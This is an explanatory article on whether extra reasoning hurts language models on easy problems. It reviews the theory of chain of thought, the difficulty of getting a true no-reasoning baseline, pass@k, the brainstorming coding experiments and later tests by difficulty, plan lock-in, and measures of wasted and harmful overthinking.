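# Extra reasoning on easy problems in large language models: overthinking, recalled solutions and adaptive reasoning

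## What it means to make a model reason more

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A user can ask it to answer a problem immediately or to write out some reasoning first. Written reasoning greatly raises accuracy on many tasks, and most leading models now produce it unprompted. It also takes more time and money, and on some problems it lowers accuracy. Researchers use "overthinking" to mean reasoning that continues after it stops being useful. Many suspect that it does the most harm on easy problems, perhaps because the model has already seen the solutions in training.

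### Tokens and written steps

Language models read and write tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. Each new token takes one pass through a fixed stack of layers, whether the question is easy or hard, so the usual way to use more computation on a hard question is to write more tokens before the answer.

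Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made this precise for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. When a transformer answers directly, its number of layers limits how many operations it can perform one after another. Writing T steps first raises that limit to T, because each token goes back in as input and the next pass can build on it. They proved that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, answering directly, can solve only problems that very shallow logic circuits can solve. Such circuits cannot tell whether a long string of bits has an odd number of ones. With T written steps, the same kind of transformer can solve anything that a circuit with T logic gates can. In the proof, each written token records the output of one gate.

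They also trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. One task was to work out the combined effect of a long series of shuffles of five objects, each applied to the result of the one before. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the same as guessing among five options. Models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements solved the task well. Because a network can do much of addition modulo 7 in parallel, shallow models could solve it at moderate lengths without written steps, though the steps still helped on long inputs.

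*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that a model gains very little if the number of reasoning steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but gains a clear new ability if it grows in proportion to the length. The text a model generates also serves as working memory. In the proofs surveyed in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), the model simulates a computer by keeping the machine's state and memory contents in that text.

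These theorems concern what some transformer could compute as inputs get longer, so they predict little about how a particular model will do on a school arithmetic question. They do suggest why easy problems might differ. When a single pass is enough to get the answer, the problem doesn't need the computation that further steps add, but each step, right or wrong, still becomes input for what follows.

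Direct answering means giving the answer, or the program, without writing any reasoning first. A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer. A direct answer y to a question x comes from the distribution p(y | x). With a chain of thought, the model first samples some reasoning r from p(r | x) and then an answer from p(y | x, r). *The Curse of CoT* (2025) makes the same distinction.

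Chain of thought and direct answering can differ greatly in accuracy. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared them on 25 tasks. Chain of thought raised mean accuracy from 46% to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models, but it did worse than direct answering on some tasks. They then adjusted the models' internal state once, before the models generated any text, in a direction built separately for each question. Accuracy rose to 85% and 86%, with a tenth of the tokens. Building those directions requires knowing the right answers, so the method is an oracle that nobody could deploy, but it is evidence that these models can often reach an answer without a long written derivation, even where direct answering fails.

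### Four kinds of extra reasoning

Studies of "more reasoning" have tested at least four different changes.

The easiest way to make a model reason more is to add a line such as "let's think step by step" to the prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

Idea-first prompting also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the model first writes a plan or several candidate ideas, and then a solution based on them. The brainstorming method in *Think Outside the Code* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2023) uses a separately trained network to rank the ideas, and only the selected idea goes on to the coding step. A wrong program can therefore come from bad ideas, a bad choice among them, or bad coding.

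*Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate reasoning trace, working through a question step by step. Developers usually make one by changing an existing model's weights, first fine-tuning it on worked examples and then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and a program rewards the correct ones. In the recipe DeepSeek published for its R1 model, the reward depends on the final answer and the format, not the reasoning in between. This kind of training was enough for models to learn habits such as backtracking and correcting their own mistakes. The models do not seem to compute more deeply per token than before, and the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gains to longer text.

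Another way to get more reasoning is to use a single reasoning model and raise its token budget (a cap on the length of the reasoning) or its effort setting (a control that commercial developers offer). An effort setting can affect more than the length of the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, higher effort in that coding tool also makes the model read more files, check more of its work and get further through a task before it asks the user anything.

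A result about one of these changes may not hold for another. Suppose a step-by-step prompt makes an ordinary chat model worse at simple sums. The loss could vanish in a reasoning model, which has had a great deal of training in recovering from bad steps, while the chat model may have had little. A reasoning model could also have different problems, since its traces can be many times longer than anything a prompt produces from a chat model. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one doesn't isolate the effect of more reasoning, because the two differ in their training as well as in how much they write. A comparison of low with high effort usually involves reasoning at both settings, so it measures the effect of the additional reasoning but not how the model would have done with none.

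### The hidden baseline

Any test of extra reasoning needs a condition without it, which has become hard to get. Several current models do not offer one. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models lists an effort setting of "none", but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. Google's developer guide says that the "minimal" level of its Gemini models does not guarantee that thinking is off. Prompting a model not to think may also fail. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Claude Fable 5.1 from thinking but did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above.

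The problem is subtler in open models whose reasoning can be switched off. Alibaba's Qwen3 has a "no-think" mode that leaves the block reserved for reasoning empty. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared what the 8-billion-parameter version wrote after the empty block with the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode.

| | Qwen3-8B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, "no-think" | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
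|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics), accuracy | 63% | 24% | 7% |
| AIME24, mean length in tokens | 11,395 | 4,062 | 1,729 |
| MATH500 (mathematics), accuracy | 93% | 83% | 60% |
| MATH500, mean length in tokens | 4,384 | 958 | 703 |
| MATH500, uses of "wait", "hmm" and the like | 83,703 | 646 | 0 |

A second language model, used as a judge, detected reasoning in the visible text of 92 to 100% of the "no-think" answers across three sizes of Qwen3 and three benchmarks. Switching thinking off clearly has an effect, but the result is closer to short reasoning than to none. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) similarly calls the mode "a softened form of thinking".

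The baseline in the right-hand column lacks second thoughts but still includes a chain of thought, so it is not strictly direct answering. Its 703 tokens are far more than are needed to state the answer to a mathematics problem, and the sample prompt that Wang and colleagues print includes an instruction to reason step by step.

Training can make the two modes even harder to distinguish. Several groups have reported large gains from training models of this kind in no-think mode only, but these gains may come from increased thinking behaviour rather than better direct answering. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, tested this on 120 competition problems by measuring the average difference between a model's internal activations in its two modes, then shifting the activations along that difference. Shifting the original models toward thinking mode, without further training, reproduced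 92 to 110% of the best trained version's gain. Shifting trained versions back removed 42 to 79% of their gains in the nine cases where training had both raised accuracy and moved the model toward thinking mode. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) also attributes a large part of such gains to behaviour carried over from thinking mode.

Models also sometimes fail to reason before answering when asked to. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) asked GPT-4 to reason before giving a score, but it sometimes gave no reasoning, and sometimes gave the score first and the reasons afterwards. The experimenters had to rewrite their instructions before they could test the chain-of-thought condition.

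Either failure tends to shrink the measured difference between the two conditions, whether that difference is a benefit or a harm. A study that finds no effect of reasoning on easy problems may have compared two conditions in which the model reasoned. Researchers can address this by enforcing the baseline, for instance by accepting only the answer, and then checking that the model followed it. Reading the visible output catches reasoning that has moved there. For commercial models that hide their reasoning, token counts help, since OpenAI and Google both report how many reasoning tokens a request used.

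### Accuracy and pass@k

Accuracy is the share of problems that a model answers correctly. Models pick tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Studies, especially those of programming, often let the model try several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct, so pass@1 is the expected accuracy of a single attempt.

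The usual way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For each problem, draw n samples, count the number c that are correct, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. The benchmark score is the average over problems.

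If 3 of 10 samples are correct, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30 for k = 1. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five samples contain only wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Putting 0.30 into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives only 0.83. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Method A writes nearly the same program every time, and it solves one problem on all 10 attempts and the other on none. Its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 0.50, because repeating a wrong program does not help. Method B tries varied approaches and gets 3 out of 10 right on each problem. Its pass@1 is 0.30, but its pass@5 is 0.92. A is better for someone who takes the first answer, and B is better for someone with a reliable set of tests to pick out the working program.

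Real scores show the same crossing. On the 165 test problems of CodeContests, a set of competition programming tasks, Li, Xue and colleagues found that a chain-of-thought prompt lowered ChatGPT's pass@1 from 4.5% to 2.9% and raised its pass@100 from 18.2% to 23.4%. More varied samples would explain this, but the scores alone do not prove it. With reasoning models, the pattern can reverse. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had such models skip their thinking stage and write a solution directly, and as k grew they matched or beat the same models with thinking on. So reasoning can lower scores at one k but not at another, and whether a larger k favors it depends on the kind of reasoning.

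### The claim and the argument built on it

The claim under study is that making a language model reason or produce ideas before it answers raises its score on hard problems but lowers it on easy ones. The proposed explanation is that solutions to easy problems are common in the model's training data, so it can recall them.

The first half of that sentence is the basis of a practical argument for adaptive reasoning, the policy that a model should reason only as much as each problem needs. The argument assumes that extra reasoning hurts on easy problems and helps on hard ones, and that a system can tell the two apart before it has done the reasoning the policy is meant to avoid.

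The argument requires a system to tell easy problems from hard ones before doing much reasoning. If a model can find out that a problem was easy only by working through it, most of the saving is lost, and a system that mistakes hard problems for easy ones will withhold the reasoning they need. The argument doesn't require extra reasoning to harm performance on easy problems, because if it merely wasted tokens, cutting it would still save money and time. The explanation about recall could also be false and the policy still sound, if easy problems suffer for some other reason.

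## The brainstorming experiment and later tests of it

*Think Outside the Code*, a May 2023 paper by Li and colleagues, is an early source for the claim that extra thinking hurts on easy problems. The researchers had ChatGPT brainstorm before writing programs, which raised its single-attempt score on competition problems and lowered it on simpler ones. Two later studies compared planned and unplanned code at each level of difficulty, and neither found the same overall pattern.

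### How the brainstorming worked

Li and colleagues used four different prompts to ask ChatGPT for an approach to each problem in words, without code. In two of the prompts, they also asked it to work out from the input size how fast the program had to be, and in another they asked it to prefer simple solutions. The ranking network then picked one idea for ChatGPT to turn into code.

One example in the paper is the problem of splitting a whole number n into two positive whole numbers with the smallest possible least common multiple. Trying every pair is correct but too slow. A faster method is to split n as evenly as possible, but this can give the wrong answer. It splits 9 into 4 and 5, whose least common multiple is 20, while 3 and 6 have a least common multiple of 6. Using the largest factor of n (other than n itself) as one of the two numbers works. Brainstorming can produce all three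 ideas, so a good result depends on picking the right one.

To train the ranker, Li and colleagues generated programs from many ideas, ran them on test cases, and labeled each idea by whether its program passed. For the main benchmark, this gave 17,000 correct examples and 64,000 incorrect ones. In brainstorming, ChatGPT first writes down ideas and the trained ranker then chooses among them, so a gain over direct answering could come from either step.

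### What the scores show

The main benchmark was APPS, whose 5,000 test problems carry one of three labels: introductory, interview or competition. Li and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem with each method, enough to estimate pass@k up to k = 100. These were ChatGPT's scores, in percent:

| APPS level | Metric | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Brainstorming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
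| Introductory | pass@1 | 51.8 | 42.7 | 46.5 |
| Introductory | pass@5 | 66.9 | 62.6 | 66.1 |
| Introductory | pass@100 | 83.4 | 81.8 | 85.8 |
| Interview | pass@1 | 21.0 | 16.0 | 18.1 |
| Interview | pass@5 | 35.3 | 30.3 | 33.9 |
| Interview | pass@100 | 56.5 | 53.9 | 60.3 |
| Competition | pass@1 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Competition | pass@5 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 14.1 |
| Competition | pass@100 | 37.8 | 39.8 | 52.6 |

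In single attempts, brainstorming lowered ChatGPT's scores by 5.3 points on introductory problems and 2.9 on interview problems, but raised them by 1.5 on competition problems. Li and colleagues discussed this under the heading "Thinking too much is harmful for simple problems". They hypothesized that simple problems and their solutions are common in the training data, so ChatGPT can solve them directly and does worse when pushed to generate diverse ideas. They didn't test this hypothesis, for example by checking whether ChatGPT had seen the introductory problems or by comparing familiar problems with unfamiliar ones of the same difficulty.

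Several of the paper's results fit the heading poorly. Chain of thought lowered pass@1 at all three difficulty levels. Compared with direct answering, the score fell by 18% on introductory problems, 24% on interview problems and 23% on competition problems, so the relative loss was smallest on the easiest problems. Prompting ChatGPT to reason step by step seems to have made its single attempts worse in general.

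With 100 attempts per problem, brainstorming beat direct answering at every difficulty level, and it raised the score on introductory problems from 83.4% to 85.8%. Its effect on these simple problems was mixed, since ChatGPT became less likely to solve one on any single try but slightly more likely to solve it at least once in a hundred.

Brainstorming helped on easy problems in another of the paper's tests, which used 100 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practice for job interviews. Pass@1 rose from 50.8% to 64.3% on easy problems, from 13.0% to 25.6% on medium ones and from 0.7% to 3.7% on hard ones. The easy problems had the largest gain in percentage points. Li and colleagues do not explain why brainstorming had the opposite effect on easy problems in APPS.

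Their remaining results come from CodeContests, a set of competition problems. Brainstorming raised pass@1 from 4.5% to 7.0% on the test problems and from 6.7% to 8.6% on the somewhat easier validation problems, relative gains of 55% and 29%. The larger relative gain on the harder set supports the part of the claim about hard problems, but neither set contains problems simple enough to test the part about simple ones.

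### Variety and single attempts

As with chain of thought on CodeContests, more varied programs would explain why the success rate falls with one attempt but rises with a hundred. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) argued that sampling a model repeatedly is wasteful because it tends to write nearly the same wrong program each time. They built PlanSearch to force the model to try different ideas.

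PlanSearch first asks the model for observations about the problem, usually three to six. It then asks the model to derive further observations from every combination of up to two of these. For each resulting set of observations, the model writes a solution in words, then writes another assuming the first is wrong. Finally, the model turns every solution into pseudocode and then into Python, usually producing 300 to 400 programs per problem. Many of the observations may be false, which the designers accept because the purpose is variety.

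LiveCodeBench is a benchmark of competition-style problems sorted by date, so testers can avoid those a model may have trained on. On its recent problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 55.6% within 200 ordinary attempts and 77.0% within 200 PlanSearch attempts. GPT-4o's score rose from 60.6% to 73.0%. But PlanSearch often lowered pass@1, most notably for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this benchmark. Wang, Cassano and colleagues explain that spreading attempts over more ideas makes any particular idea less likely to come up, but raises the chance that at least one is right.

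They also measured variety. A language model compared pairs of programs for the same problem and judged whether they used similar ideas. The diversity score is

D = 1 − (number of similar pairs) / (number of all pairs)

so D is 0 when every program uses the same idea and 1 when no two do. Methods and models with a higher D gained much more from extra attempts.

This could produce the 2023 pattern without any recall of solutions. On an easy problem, the obvious approach usually works. If a model takes that approach 90% of the time, but finds a working idea only 60% of the time when pushed for variety, its pass@1 falls from 0.90 to 0.60, though at least one of five attempts would still succeed 99% of the time. On a hard problem where the obvious approach fails, the same push might raise pass@1 from 0 to 0.10. Li and colleagues found that brainstorming made ChatGPT's programs more varied, but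 they gave no measurements by difficulty level, so neither this account nor theirs has been tested on APPS.

The loss in single-attempt accuracy can often be recovered in programming, because many problems come with a few sample tests. When Wang, Cassano and colleagues discarded every program that failed those tests, PlanSearch's pass@1 rose well above that of ordinary sampling, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 77% with 20 submissions instead of the 200 it had needed without this filtering. However, each PlanSearch program takes about 1,400 tokens, against 244 for an ordinary one, and the method starts to outperform ordinary sampling only at around 10,000 tokens per problem. It barely helped o1-mini, an early reasoning model, whose pass@200 rose from 90.8% to 91.3%.

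### Later results by difficulty

In *Chain of Grounded Objectives*, Yeo, Hwang and Ma (2025) split their LiveCodeBench results by the benchmark's own labels of easy, medium and hard. One model they tested was GPT-3.5-Turbo, from the family behind ChatGPT in 2023, so the comparison with the brainstorming experiment is fairly close. In the "self-planning" condition, the model wrote a plan and then coded from it.

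| Model and condition (pass@1, %) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, direct | 60.6 | 22.6 | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, self-planning | 60.6 | 28.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, direct | 69.7 | 31.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, self-planning | 81.0 | 38.1 | 15.6 |

Planning did not change one model's score on easy problems and greatly raised the other's, but it slightly lowered both models' scores on hard problems. Yeo and colleagues tried four other methods that had the models write something before the code, including chain of thought, and none lowered either model's score on easy problems. Their own method, in which the model lists what the program must achieve instead of the steps to get there, raised both models' scores at all three difficulty levels.

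Differences in sampling and prompting may matter. In 2023, Li and colleagues sampled with a good deal of randomness and drew ideas from four prompts. Yeo and colleagues later had the models choose the most likely token every time, so each model used its single most likely plan. If variety caused the loss on APPS, the loss would largely disappear in the later setup.

Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, ran a similar test on 19 models. They collected 83 problems from seven contests that the major programming sites do not host, which makes it less likely, though not impossible, that the models had seen the solutions. They ranked the problems in each contest by how many human teams had solved them and divided them into thirds. Each model had one attempt per problem in each of three conditions: with no plan, with a plan it had written itself, and with a plan by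 the person who set or tested the problem. A program counted only if it passed the contest's full set of tests. The averages over the 19 models were:

| Problems | No plan | Own plan | Expert's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third (26) | 41.3% | 43.1% | 59.9% |
| Middle third (28) | 22.2% | 21.6% | 39.1% |
| Hardest third (29) | 8.0% | 6.5% | 16.5% |

The models' own plans raised the average by 1.8 points on the easiest third of problems, but lowered it by 0.5 on the middle third and 1.5 on the hardest. This is the reverse of the 2023 pattern, but the differences are small and uneven. The gain on the easiest third comes to nine problems across all 19 models, and DeepSeek-R1 accounts for seven of them. Eight models improved on that third, seven got worse and four stayed the same. The loss on the hardest third is more consistent. Of the 12 models that solved any of those problems without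 a plan, eight solved fewer with one.

Only GPT-5 follows the old pattern, with changes of −3.8 points, 0 and +6.9. It solved one fewer easy problem and two more hard ones, which could easily be chance.

Some models also reasoned before coding in the no-plan condition. Hadhoud and colleagues ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and OpenAI's o3 at medium, so for these two the written plan was added to reasoning they did in every condition. Eight of the 19 models are closer to the ChatGPT of 2023 because they answer without a separate thinking stage (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-Coder, two Llama models and Gemma 3). When these eight used their own plans, their combined solutions fell from 46 to 38 on the easiest third of problems, rose from 11 to 14 on the middle third, and fell from 6 to 2 on the hardest third. This is some sign of a loss on easy problems in ordinary chat models,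 but they lost an even larger share of their few successes on the hardest ones. These results deserve little weight because the numbers are small and the models were grouped after the fact.

Both studies used problems meant to be new to the models. The recall hypothesis predicts harm only where a model has already seen the solution, so it could still be true despite these results. The results fit less well with the broader claim that thinking first hurts on easy problems and helps on hard ones.

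### Locked into a flawed plan

In the 2026 study, expert plans helped at every difficulty level, adding 18.6 points on the easiest third of problems, 16.9 on the middle third and 8.5 on the hardest. Being given a plan therefore doesn't stop a model from solving easy problems. Because an expert's plan also supplies knowledge the model may lack, the result is weak evidence on whether the model should write its own, but it does suggest that the quality of the plan matters a great deal.

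The quality of a plan depends on more than its correctness. DeepSeek-R1 did better on the easiest third of the problems with its own plans (88.5%) than with the experts' plans (65.4%). The experts wrote for people who know the standard techniques of competitive programming, while the models tend to spell out each step.

Hadhoud and colleagues attribute the losses to lock-in, where a plan that is incomplete, too complex or subtly wrong can commit the model to a bad approach. In their setup, the model writes the plan once and cannot revise it, then receives it at the coding stage with an instruction to follow it "exactly". If the plan rests on a false assumption, code that follows it perfectly will still fail. A model given only the problem isn't tied to a plan and may choose a better approach.

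One of their problems shows how this happens. Arts and computing students sit in a row of paired seats, and a student may move only into an empty seat directly alongside. The task is to decide whether every computing student can end up paired with an arts student. Students can't pass each other, so their order never changes, but DeepSeek-R1's plan assumed that they could sit anywhere. One sample case has four arts students and three computing students in four pairs of seats. The correct answer is no, because the computing student at the end of the line has only one neighbor, an arts student whom another computing student also needs. A program that faithfully followed the plan would answer yes.

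An experienced competitive programmer checked 22 plans by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 without knowing which model had written which. Twelve of the 15 correct plans led to programs that passed, while none of the seven incorrect plans did. This fits lock-in but doesn't establish it, because a model that misunderstands a problem while planning might also have failed it without a plan.

Wang, Cassano and colleagues had found something similar with GPT-4o-mini. They took 75 problems that it solved only on some attempts, had it write five ideas for each, and generated 25 programs from every idea. With the idea held constant, success rates moved toward either 0% or 100%, so more attempts at coding a bad idea rarely help.

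Changing the plan while keeping the problem and the coding model the same gives better evidence. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, using models from several developers on two recent benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.8-27B scored 58.3% with no plan and 71.1% with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol. Plans from the older and weaker Qwen3.5-27B lowered its score to 50.9%.

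Wang, Sun and colleagues also report results for 14 models that coded from their own plans. Pass@1 fell in 17 of 28 comparisons with direct answering. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from 65.1% to 56.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 65.7% to 66.9%. The setup may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers switched off thinking where they could and told the models to leave deliberation and discarded approaches out of the plan. Such a plan is close to a direct answer in prose, and the model has to commit to it before working anything out. They did not split the results by difficulty.

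Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, examined more closely how wrong a plan must be before it lowers a model's score. They placed a block of comments describing a solution in words at the start of a small model's program and let the model continue from there. Comments that stronger models had written for their own correct solutions raised pass@1 by 17.2 points on average. The experimenters then had a language model corrupt either the name of the algorithm or one key step in each block. With the corrupted comments, three of the four small models fell back to about the score they had with no such comments, and only Qwen3-8B scored significantly lower than without them, at 48.2% against 53.6%.

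Comments written for an entirely different problem did far more harm, lowering pass@1 by 20.8 points, compared with 17.9 points for random text of the same length. This difference suggests that the models were following the content of the comments.

Plans that models wrote for themselves made little difference. Pan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B plan before coding, in one step and in two. Scores changed by −0.6 to +1.9 points, and none of the changes were statistically significant. Asking for a block of comments at the top of the program had larger effects that varied by model. Of 14 models, five got significantly worse and one, DeepSeek-V3.2, got significantly better.

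Irrelevant comments lowered scores mainly on easy problems. Pan and colleagues point out that the small models would often have solved these problems unaided. A misleading plan can lower a model's score only on problems it would otherwise have solved, and most of those are easy. Bad plans can therefore do harm mainly on easy problems even if the solutions were not in the model's training data.

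## Wasted reasoning and harmful reasoning

A reasoning model can keep checking and revising for thousands of tokens, whereas a model that codes from a finished plan has little room to change its approach. The reasoning model may therefore reach a correct answer long before it stops. The text after that point is wasted reasoning if the model keeps the answer, and harmful overthinking if it ends on a wrong one. Waste is fairly easy to see in a finished trace, but harm is harder to measure because it depends on what the model would have answered if it had stopped earlier.

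### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

The best-known example of waste comes from Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), who in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* asked several models to add 2 and 3. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, answered within 39 tokens and then solved the problem twelve more times, using 901 tokens in total. It split the sum into smaller steps, counted objects, checked by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. DeepSeek-R1 used 936 tokens. On average, the reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens on this question as ordinary chat models.

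Chen and colleagues then examined three sets of mathematics problems: ASDIV (elementary school), GSM8K (grade school word problems) and MATH500 (high school competitions). They had a language model split each response into "solutions", stretches of text that each contain an answer. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct.

They measured waste with a score called outcome efficiency:

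ξ = (1/N) Σ σᵢ · T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ

Here N is the number of problems, Tᵢ is the length of response i in tokens, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer. The factor σᵢ is 1 if any solution in the response is correct and 0 otherwise. QwQ's response to 2 + 3 scores 39/901, or 4.3%. A second measure, process efficiency, is the share of tokens in solutions that take a new approach. The response's thirteen solutions used seven approaches, and its process efficiency is 35.8%.

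| Test set | Llama 3.3 70B (chat model): accuracy | Mean tokens | DeepSeek-R1: accuracy | Mean tokens | Outcome efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 95.6% | 166 | 97.1% | 845 | 45.9% |
| GSM8K | 92.6% | 220 | 96.4% | 1,056 | 48.9% |
| MATH500 | 75.4% | 553 | 96.4% | 2,704 | 51.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote about five times as much as Llama on both the easiest set, ASDIV, and the hardest, MATH500. Its accuracy was 1.5 points higher on ASDIV and 21 points higher on MATH500, though the two models differ in many ways besides answer length. Within MATH500, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 4.6 solutions per problem at the two lowest difficulty levels and 3.9 at the two highest. It still used more tokens on harder problems because each solution was longer.

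*First Try Matters* (2025) reports a similar pattern across eight models. The text after a model's first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the dataset, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Most of this text confirmed the existing answer, and the models rechecked more on easier problems.

Those small gains mean that some of the rechecking was useful. Chen and colleagues found the same when they trained QwQ on responses cut off at the first correct solution. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 93.0% to 91.0%, but only to 92.8% when the training responses kept one more correct solution. A check that changes nothing on most problems can still catch an occasional mistake, and we can tell which checks were unnecessary only afterwards.

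Outcome efficiency cannot detect when extra reasoning replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. It gives full credit to any response that contains a correct solution. If the correct answer is 5, a model that finds it and then switches to 6 scores the same as one that finds it and keeps it, provided both reach 5 at the same point and use the same number of tokens overall.

### Forcing an answer after every step

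Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured harm by checking what a model would have answered at each stage of its reasoning. They cut a finished trace at every line break and, after each cut, added a first-person sentence about suddenly having the answer, followed by the start of a final answer for the model to complete. They also forced an answer before any reasoning. A second language model extracted the answers for scoring.

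Let aᵢ be the forced answer after step i, y the correct answer, and N the number of steps. The first correct point is

τ = the smallest i for which aᵢ = y

Everything after τ counts as overthinking. It is "verbose" (wasted) if the final answer a_N is also correct, and harmful if a_N is wrong. The harmful overthinking rate H is the share of all questions on which the model reaches a correct answer at some point but ends with a wrong one.

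Caldarella and colleagues compared the models' default behavior with an oracle that stops each trace at τ. These were the results for two text-only models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form:

| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Default | Stopped at first correct point | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
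| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |

On AIME, the oracle cut Qwen3's average trace from 372 steps to 30 and raised its accuracy by 33 points. The oracle correctly answers every question that the default does, plus every question on which the model reached the right answer but did not give it as its final answer. The accuracy gain therefore always equals H, apart from rounding, and is not separate evidence of harm.

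Most of the study concerns models that answer questions about images. Caldarella and colleagues tested whether a simple form of early stopping would prevent the harm in these models. They ended a trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Mean steps | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Same answer for 5 steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
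| Same answer for 2 steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

Early stopping removed much of the waste, but accuracy fell and the harmful rate rose. Caldarella and colleagues suggest that a model may move from a right answer to a wrong one and later back again, so stopping it in between can leave it with the wrong answer.

A language model also classified 4,842 harmful traces from the image experiments by comparing each trace's last correct point with its end. Most errors were misreadings of the image or faulty logic, and calculation errors were not the largest group for any model on any benchmark. In one trace, a model correctly counted six bricks, then decided that two were missing on the right and answered five.

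### Lucky hits

An oracle that stops at the first correct answer also gets credit for lucky guesses. If a model guessed at random on a four-option question at five points along its trace, the chance that at least one guess was correct would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, but the chance that the last one was correct would be only 25%. On a set of such questions, H would be the difference, 51%, even though the extra reasoning had done no harm.

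Forced answers at neighboring points are usually alike, so the chances in a real trace are less independent than in this example. But real traces also have far more than five points. Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged 125 steps.

Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones, where a random guess is rarely right. But among image questions that the models got right at some point, the harmful share was lower for multiple choice (0.11) than for free-form answers (0.24). The text-only benchmarks showed a difference in the same direction. They conclude that the early correct answers are not due to chance.

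This is good evidence against blind guessing as the main source of the effect. It is weaker evidence against the broader objection that the model switches between a few plausible answers. That can happen just as easily on free-form questions, and if one of those answers is right, the oracle will stop whenever the model favors it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that such switching is common, with forced answers changing briefly and then changing back about three times per trace on both multiple-choice and numeric questions.

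The comparison also pools questions from different benchmarks. If the free-form questions were harder or led to longer traces, the models would have had more chances to reach the correct answer while reasoning but give a wrong final answer.

Caldarella and colleagues repeated the procedure with other random seeds, another wording for the forced answer and another model to extract it. The questions kept roughly the same order when ranked by how soon the first correct answer appeared. Pure luck would not produce such a stable ranking, but a model that regularly wavers on the same questions might.

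### Many answers from the same point

A single forced answer cannot show whether a model has solved the problem or guessed correctly. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore divided each trace into steps of about 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers after each step. They kept the reasoning up to that point fixed, so that only the answer varied. The samples give an estimate, P(k), of the model's chance of answering correctly after k steps.

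Let L(k) be the number of reasoning tokens up to step k, n the last step, and k* the earliest point at which P(k) reaches its maximum. They defined two measures:

Overthinking ratio: OR = 1 − L(k*) / L(n)

Accuracy degradation: AD = P(k*) − P(n)

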